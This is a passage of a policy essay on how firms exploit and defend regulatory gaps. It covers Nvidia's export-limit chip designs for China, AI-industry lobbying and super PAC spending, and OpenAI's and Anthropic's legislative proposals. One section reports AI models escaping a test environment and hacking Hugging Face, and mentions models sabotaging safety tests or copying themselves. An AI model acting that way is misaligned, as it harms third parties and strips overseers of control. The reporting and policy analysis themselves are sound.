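Gaps in US limits on chip exports to China have been worth more to Nvidia than any threshold in the AI laws described so far has been to a single company. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, twice built products just under the limits and sold billions of dollars' worth of them. The US government closed the first gap within about a year. It closed the second in April 2025 and agreed to reopen it three months later.

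### The A800 and the H800

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to China and said it would refuse most applications. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), was meant to keep China from using advanced computing for surveillance and military modernisation, including nuclear weapons.

A chip needed a licence only if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800.

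Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The restriction applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to lower only one of the two numbers. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The following March it announced the H800, a version of its newer and much faster H100 that it had slowed in the same way.

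Slower connections between chips hinder training somewhat, because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers can arrange the work so that chips communicate less. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s. By August 2023, Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia's chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year.

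### The 2023 correction and the H20

The Bureau corrected the rule in October 2023. According to the National Law Review, the Bureau dropped connection speed as a criterion, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence. That covered the A800 and the H800. The Bureau acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI" with military applications.

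The new rule also covered weaker chips if they had high performance for their size. Otherwise a company could have sold several small chips, each scoring under 4,800, for a customer to join together. Mondaq gives the limit as a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, where density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A lower tier began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Exporters had to at least notify the government before selling chips in this tier to China.

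Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9. Its score was 1.3% under one limit and its density was 9% under the other, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

The H20 had only 15% of the H100's score, which made it a poor chip for training. But the new limits did not cover memory speed, and the H20 could read 4 terabytes a second from its memory, against 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed matters when a model answers questions, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each word or piece of a word. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes and serves one user, an H20 can read it 57 times a second and an H100 48 times. The H20 became more useful as companies turned to reasoning models, which generate much more text.

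Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong rose from $10.3 billion in the year ending January 2024 to $17.1 billion the following year, although these totals include chips for video games. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control it the next day, but the H20 stayed outside the controls for more than a year.

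### The licence requirement and the revenue share

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and orders it had placed with suppliers, and it eventually took a charge of $4.5 billion. In the quarter that ended that month, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

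In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20%, and Huang had bargained him down.

The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. The government never published a rule requiring the 15% payment. It would have collected very little, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, so 15% would have been about $7.5 million.

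### The H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's formal rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a performance score under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, scores about 20,900.

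| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025 |
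| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

Under the January rule, total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers, an independent American laboratory had to test samples, and the seller had to certify that exports would not delay American orders. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff used the same performance thresholds as the export rule. Using an import tariff avoided the legal problem with a fee on exports.

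The government knew what the H200 could do and decided to allow its sale, so these sales are not a loophole in the sense used for the A800. Anyone who objects to them is objecting to the policy itself.

China was slow to accept the chips. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

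Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of its reported total revenue of $115.8 billion. In November the company said it had stopped the shipments, and it left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

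### Renting chips abroad

The limits applied to shipments, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent the restricted chips in a data centre in Malaysia. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

The House passed a bill to cover remote access, but the Senate had not passed it when the Bureau issued a rule on 16 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China, or owned by a parent there, access to more than 12 million points of total performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres already serving such customers above this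 level have 90 days to obtain a licence, so they have no lasting protection, unlike private high-risk systems under the EU AI Act.

The rule creates another notch. It counts together the chips in data centres that are linked to work as one, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold and how the government counts linked sites.

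Chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now also need a licence, but many American-owned companies operating there are exempt. The exemption gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones and a reason to defend the stricter rule.

The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, answered that a backlog of orders for newer chips would prevent any harm to total revenue. If she is right, the rental gap was worth far less to Nvidia than the sales it allowed, because other customers would have bought the chips. The companies that built data centres in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers have more to lose, but they have little influence in Washington.

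### What the H20 was worth

The gap that allowed H20 sales should have been very hard to close, judging by the six questions. Nvidia received almost all the benefit, so it didn't need to persuade other firms to share the cost of lobbying.

The benefit was also large. Nvidia sold or was unable to ship $7.1 billion of H20s in one quarter, which is about $28 billion a year. If half of that was profit Nvidia could not have earned elsewhere, the gap was worth $14 billion a year, around ten times the official estimate for carried interest. If investors discounted this at 10% and saw a 50% chance each year that the government would close the gap, its value to Nvidia was $14 billion / (0.10 + 0.50), or about $23 billion. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point was then worth $230 million. Nvidia disclosed about $640,000 in federal lobbying in 2024, but this is a poor measure of its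 influence because it leaves out the value of a chief executive who can meet the president.

Nvidia had also built more around the second gap than the first. The A800 and H800 were ordinary chips with slower connections, and customers elsewhere wanted similar chips. When the first gap was closed in 2023, Nvidia told investors it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results. The H20 had few buyers outside China, so Nvidia took a $4.5 billion write-down when the sales stopped. In Coate and Morris's model, a firm fights harder for a policy when moving away from it is costly, and the write-down is a measure of that cost.

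Some things also made the gap harder to defend. Anyone could see it by comparing the H20's specifications with the limits, and members of Congress from both parties wanted it closed. Nvidia is also not a sympathetic victim, which may be why it has publicly argued more about American leadership than about its own losses.

### Why the 2023 correction lasted longer

Neither correction needed a vote in Congress, and in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security also skipped the usual step of publishing a proposal. The Bureau defended this in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and argued that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The year it took to correct the chip limits gave those buyers time to stockpile A800s. Industry still had a say in the new limits, since the Bureau answered comments on 78 topics and consulted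 its technical advisory committees, on which companies sit.

The 2023 correction met less resistance partly because Nvidia lost less from it and partly because the government had a clearer purpose. The Biden administration treated chip limits as a security measure and refused to trade them for other things. In 2025 the Trump administration wanted security too, but it also wanted revenue, Chinese rare-earth magnets and a trade truce, and chip licences could help it get all three.

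The April 2025 measure was easy to reverse because officials had imposed it by telling particular companies that they needed licences. To undo it, they only had to start granting licences, without publishing anything. A published rule was only slightly more durable. The H200 scores more than three times the limit of 4,800 that the Bureau kept in 2023, and the government went from announcing the sales to issuing a final rule in just over five weeks. Like the 2023 correction, the January rule was exempt from advance public comment. The 2023 correction lasted longer than the 2025 measure, but it was partly undone after 27 months.

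An agency that can close a gap in weeks can open one just as quickly. Reformers who find Congress too slow to fix carried interest might welcome that speed, but the carried interest tax break has never become more generous because a president changed his mind.

### Should America sell the chips?

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Most AI programmers write software for Nvidia's platform, CUDA, and moving it to another company's chips takes work. Nvidia says that if it leaves China, developers there will switch to Huawei's chips, giving Huawei the money and users to compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The administration adopted much of this argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers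 to become "addicted" to American technology, and Kessler said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security that H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

Opponents answer that chips add to China's computing power whatever software they run. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so at the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The same number of H20s would need more than six months. China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips, because export controls also restrict the equipment and memory that its factories need. Opponents add that the Chinese government intends to replace Nvidia anyway and will use American chips only until it can.

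Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its domestic chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. If so, Chinese officials share Nvidia's view that its sales hold Chinese chipmakers back. But their refusal to keep relying on Nvidia also shows that the dependence Nvidia wants to preserve lasts only as long as Beijing permits it. The case for selling is therefore more convincing about what sales would do than about whether Washington can carry out the policy alone. The case against selling seems stronger for the H200 than it was for the H20, because the H200 provides much more extra computing power and provides it immediately, while any dependence takes years to develop.

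### Lobbying or trade diplomacy?

Nvidia and trade negotiators often wanted the same thing at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a decision. In early April 2025, Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club that reportedly cost $1 million a head, and the press reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. The government imposed the restriction that same week, in the middle of a tariff war with China, so access to the president was evidently not enough on its own to prevent it.

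The July reversal has two good explanations. One is that Huang met Trump shortly before it. The other is that China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April, and Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal to get the magnets back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called the H20 a bargaining chip in the talks, although in June he had denied any exchange of chips for rare earths. The public record doesn't show whether either cause would have been enough alone.

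Nvidia wanted the H200 sales more than China did. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reports that even before the January rule, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said that China was rejecting the chips. Chinese officials would presumably have welcomed them if the decision to allow the sales had been mainly a concession to Beijing. In the same weeks, Nvidia was also lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, a bill backed by Microsoft and Anthropic that would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips. Congress left the bill out of its annual defence law. The January rule's requirement that exports not delay American orders looks like a partial concession to the bill's supporters.

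The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. He may have been responding to Nvidia's influence or simply carrying out the president's policy.

The events of November 2026 point to both causes. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Within about a week, the government had tightened the rules on remote access and Nvidia had given up its licensed sales. The government tightened the rules on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. If diplomacy alone had guided it, it would probably have waited. Nvidia's loss of influence plausibly explains why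 it didn't, though the scandal also made the gap more visible and harder to defend.

But Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Treasury leads much of the trade negotiation with China, so officials responsible for diplomacy wrote the stricter rule, while the Bureau, which is responsible for export control, only issued it.

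## How AI companies have lobbied over gaps in the rules

Billions of dollars in Nvidia's sales depended on the details of the export limits. Companies that develop AI models have much less at stake in any one definition or threshold, but within a few years they have built large political operations and used them to weaken AI laws. In 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, also asked for rules that would narrow gaps they benefited from.

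### Lobbying legislators

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

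The specialist AI companies spend less, but their budgets are growing. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's first-quarter spending at $1.6 million and OpenAI's at $1 million. In the second quarter they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Spending rose again in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Private equity also organised when Congress threatened its tax break, but that break was already decades old, whereas AI companies organised while Congress was still debating its first law on frontier models.

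These totals are hard to connect to particular gaps because American disclosure forms list the issues and bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on topics including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company has generally wanted stricter export controls.

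The effect of lobbying is easier to see in the text of a bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, which fits the Assembly committee's list of changes made to satisfy opponents. That campaign created gaps rather than defending existing ones. No comparable campaign to keep the $500 million revenue threshold seems to have followed, perhaps because nobody has seriously tried to lower it.

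### Expertise, and two attempts to study capture

Legislators often have to ask the industry how its technology works before they can decide what a law should cover, which gives companies influence even without threats or donations. In an early study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how this influence works in American AI policy. They were looking for regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest.

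Wei held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, some of them in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

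| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping what officials see as the problem | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they know far more than their critics. These details include compute thresholds and definitions. A European researcher said that companies had tried to broaden the EU AI Act's open-source exemption and raise its compute threshold.

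Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. Most also thought that American AI policy had not yet been captured. These are the opinions of a small group. Donations were described as important in only four interviews, but the interviews took place before AI companies' executives and investors set up their own election committees.

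In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count instances of capture. They defined 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The team found 249 instances.

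The number depends heavily on which articles the team read and how it classified them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers collected but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people labelled each article independently, and for 35 of the 100 articles they had no mechanism in common until they discussed it. The most frequent mechanisms outside public argument were companies disregarding existing laws, such as copyright and privacy law, or interpreting them in contentious ways. Many of these cases have little to do with writing new rules. Birhane and colleagues also say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

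News reports are also weak evidence of lobbying over gaps, because disputes over details such as the definition of a safety component rarely make the news. They are better evidence of how companies and officials publicly justify lighter rules. The two most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, and that it creates red tape, which appeared in 15%.

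### The 2026 elections

Money can also influence who writes the rules. In the 2026 congressional elections, two networks of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates) campaigned over AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which favours stricter rules. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

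The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour, by Stan's figures. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted a lower total of $21.3 million, which was 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore probably didn't gain a vote for lighter rules, but it showed other legislators that writing an AI law could lead to millions of dollars being spent against them.

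The networks were more cautious in the general election. By late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, Sledge found. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

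Election spending can help defend a gap even when it doesn't change who wins. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where a donor can gain the goodwill of someone who will soon vote on AI bills. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the same approach in the cryptocurrency industry. The industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races. White argues that much of these groups' leverage comes from legislators' fear of them, and that the defeats have reduced it.

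Stricter AI rules also have a wealthy supporter in Anthropic, which has given $40 million to Public First Action, according to Earle (2026) in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Earle calls the recipient a super PAC, whereas Sledge describes a nonprofit associated with Public First and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the company's money on elections. Becker's theory depends on organised groups that oppose a privilege, and in AI one of the best-funded is a company that the rules would cover. But both networks' aims are much broader than any one gap, so their spending is weak evidence of how hard companies will defend a particular exemption.

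### OpenAI's request to California

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. None of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The public learned of the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

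On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. No other major AI company had yet called for changes to the law.

This gap had benefited OpenAI by letting it keep quiet about a serious failure, but the company asked legislators to close it. The gap was probably worth little to OpenAI, because Hugging Face could have revealed the hack itself. OpenAI was also already rewriting its safety rules in response to the hack, so it would have paid part of the cost of monitoring anyway.

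The request was also narrow. OpenAI defined the incidents the law should cover as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would not seem to cover a model that sabotaged OpenAI's own safety tests or copied itself within the company's network. OpenAI made the request only ten days before California's legislative session ended, which left little time to pass an amendment that year.

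### How preemption protects a gap

California's legislature can act on a request like OpenAI's, but it could lose that power if federal law preempted, or displaced, state law. If Congress passed a law with a gap in it and barred the states from regulating the same subject, only Congress could close the gap.

This can make the gap much more valuable. Suppose it saves a company $20 million a year, and three states each have a 10% chance of closing it in any given year. One state would be enough, because developers are unlikely to build separate models for each. The chance that at least one state acts is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. At a discount rate of 10%, the gap is worth

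$20 million / (0.10 + 0.27) = $54 million

If only Congress can act, and has a 5% chance of doing so each year, the gap is worth

$20 million / (0.10 + 0.05) = $133 million

Preemption would more than double the value of the gap even if the federal rule were no more lenient than the state ones.

Supporters of preemption also have good arguments. One national rule would save companies from complying with many different laws, and a single correction by Congress would apply everywhere. But the second advantage depends on Congress making corrections, and Congress has failed to close the carried interest tax break for almost twenty years. Congress has also been unwilling to displace state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge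 state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot displace a state law by itself.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft classifies a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

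Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's main provisions. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

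The government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

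Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. The table follows the comparison in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required, with standards and licensing | Required, but can certify themselves |
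| State laws that govern frontier AI | Displaced | Displaced |
| State orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk | Not specifically barred | Barred |
| Company security, loss of containment and automated AI research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

David Sacks thought Anthropic's draft covered too much, because its threshold would eventually apply to start-ups. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St., he granted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. At the price assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can already afford, and more will as computing gets cheaper. But a threshold of 10^26 would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. A lower threshold that applied only to large developers, as Anthropic had proposed in June, could cover such models without covering most start-ups.

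Safety advocates thought the draft required too little. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, a court deciding whether to block a model must consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thought a court order against a model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

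Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because state laws would also be displaced, only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter, and anyone defending a gap would only have to block that act.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. Cimino wrote that the draft turned ideas Anthropic had advocated for months into legislative language, and that it did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law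 that did not constrain regulation.

Cimino argued that the power to block a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody could use the power when needed. He said the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. California uses them mainly to define the risks that a developer must assess and report. The draft uses them to decide when the government can stop a model, and a threshold suitable for planning may be far too high for an emergency.

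Cimino had compared the procedure with the way the government handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz objected that mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. By his account, it had already taken down Anthropic's Fable 5 without a formal procedure. That experience gave the company a reason to want a court involved, regardless of its views on safety.

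### Why ask for a stricter rule?

Both companies may have meant what they said. One of Wei's interviewees thought some AI companies sincerely want to protect public health and safety. Anthropic's compute threshold would bring more of its own models under the law, and its draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act on security. Concern for safety is a less convincing explanation for the self-certified evaluators or denying the Commerce Department any power to raise standards.

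Reputation seems to matter more in OpenAI's case. The company opposed SB 53 until its own models had broken into another company, and then asked for a rule against that kind of incident. It may also have learned from the hack, which exposed a gap that few people had thought about. Either reason would have led OpenAI to make the same request at the same time.

A company might also want to burden its rivals. If a law costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 10% for one with $50 million. Anthropic already has to meet the EU's duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so an American law with the same threshold would cost it less than a start-up that had never sold in Europe. But cheap audits also help small developers, and a company that mainly wanted to burden them would have asked for expensive ones.

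Supporting a moderate rule can also prevent a stricter one. Suppose a developer sees a 50% chance of a law that would cost it $100 million and otherwise expects no law. Its expected cost is $50 million, so it gains by backing a law that costs $30 million and rules out the stricter one, while appearing to favour regulation. Much of Anthropic's draft fits this explanation, because the draft would have displaced state laws when, according to Hashim, stronger ones were imminent. Hashim argues that Anthropic wanted to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. Cimino's explanation, that Congress will not pass a bill without preemption, is also plausible, and the promised revision would weaken the case for a self-interested explanation.

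Neither of these gaps was worth much to its beneficiary, so neither request refutes the theory that companies defend valuable gaps. Anthropic was willing to accept more reports and audits, which are cheap for a company of its size, but it was much more protective of its freedom to release models, on which its revenue depends. Companies pressed for lighter rules where more money depended on the gap itself, as with Nvidia's chips, or where an industry wanted relief from a costly duty, as the machinery makers did.

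### Strict rules can protect incumbents too

A strict rule can bring firms extra profit by keeping competitors out, which gives them the same reasons to defend the rule that other firms have to defend a loophole. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies his argument to AI, where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

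R Street, a free-market think tank, uses a version of the "Bootleggers and Baptists" argument. The economist Bruce Yandle named it after bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because the bans removed their legal competitors. In R Street's account, sincere safety advocates supply the moral case for AI regulation, and large developers use it to obtain rules that cost smaller rivals more. Strong competition gives the developers a motive. R Street cites research finding that five or six companies have taken turns at the frontier, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

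This shows why incumbents might want protection, but not that they have obtained it. SB 53's revenue threshold spares smaller companies the heavier duties, the opposite of what an incumbent would want. One of Wei's interviewees doubted that regulatory barriers matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That objection is weaker if developers can train some of the best models with fewer than 10^26 operations, although experiments add a lot to the cost. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of regulatory capture, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as an example. Its founders later financed Leading the Future.

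R Street would rely more on private governance, such as insurance and voluntary standards, and expects competition to punish anyone who gives false assurances of safety. Bullock expects competition among evaluators to have the opposite effect. An insurer has a reason to be strict because it must pay for accidents, but an evaluator has a reason to be lenient when the developer is its customer. R Street also offers credit-rating agencies as a model, but before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and many that got top ratings later failed.

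Dean Ball, a policy analyst, worries about incumbents outside the AI industry. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written in 2024 about California's SB 1047, he imagines a new agency that regulates frontier models but finds few catastrophic risks to police. Parents begin to use AI for schooling, which threatens teachers' jobs, and the teachers' unions press legislators to respond. The agency wants to prove its value and protect its budget, so it starts to examine how schools use the models it already regulates, and legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball extends the list of threatened groups to health care, finance, law and the media, and accepts that AI companies could also capture a regulator.

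Ball's example is a thought experiment about a bill that never became law, but it shows a real drawback of flexible rules. The agency in the bill could have changed the compute threshold for fine-tuned models at will. This power would have let it close a gap quickly, but also extend the law to uses the legislature never meant to regulate. California's legislators prevented both when they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's coverage.

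One of Ball's readers replied that a minimal law might be the best protection against a bad one, because legislators without an existing agency would panic after a scandal and pass something broader. After the Hugging Face hack, California had a modest law it could amend, and the change OpenAI proposed was small.

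## Ways to keep a rule correctable

California's legislature can amend SB 53 whenever it finds a gap, but companies that benefit from the gap can fight the amendment in committee, on the floor of both houses and at the governor's desk. Legislators can make later corrections easier by specifying in the original law who may change a threshold, when an exemption ends and what its users must disclose. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommended this kind of planning in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. They expected early choices about AI policy to have lasting effects, and wanted ways to update thresholds, including by replacing the metric.

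### Letting a regulator move the threshold

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission has to change the compute threshold by delegated act when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved. Under *Chapter XI*, the Commission first consults experts from each member state. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold.

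Under the EU treaties, an objection to a new threshold needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments. A company that wants to keep the old threshold therefore has to win one of those majorities, and even France and Germany together could not block the change.

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, reproduced by Public.Law, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These recommendations are only advisory. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the legislature must adopt any update.

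| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
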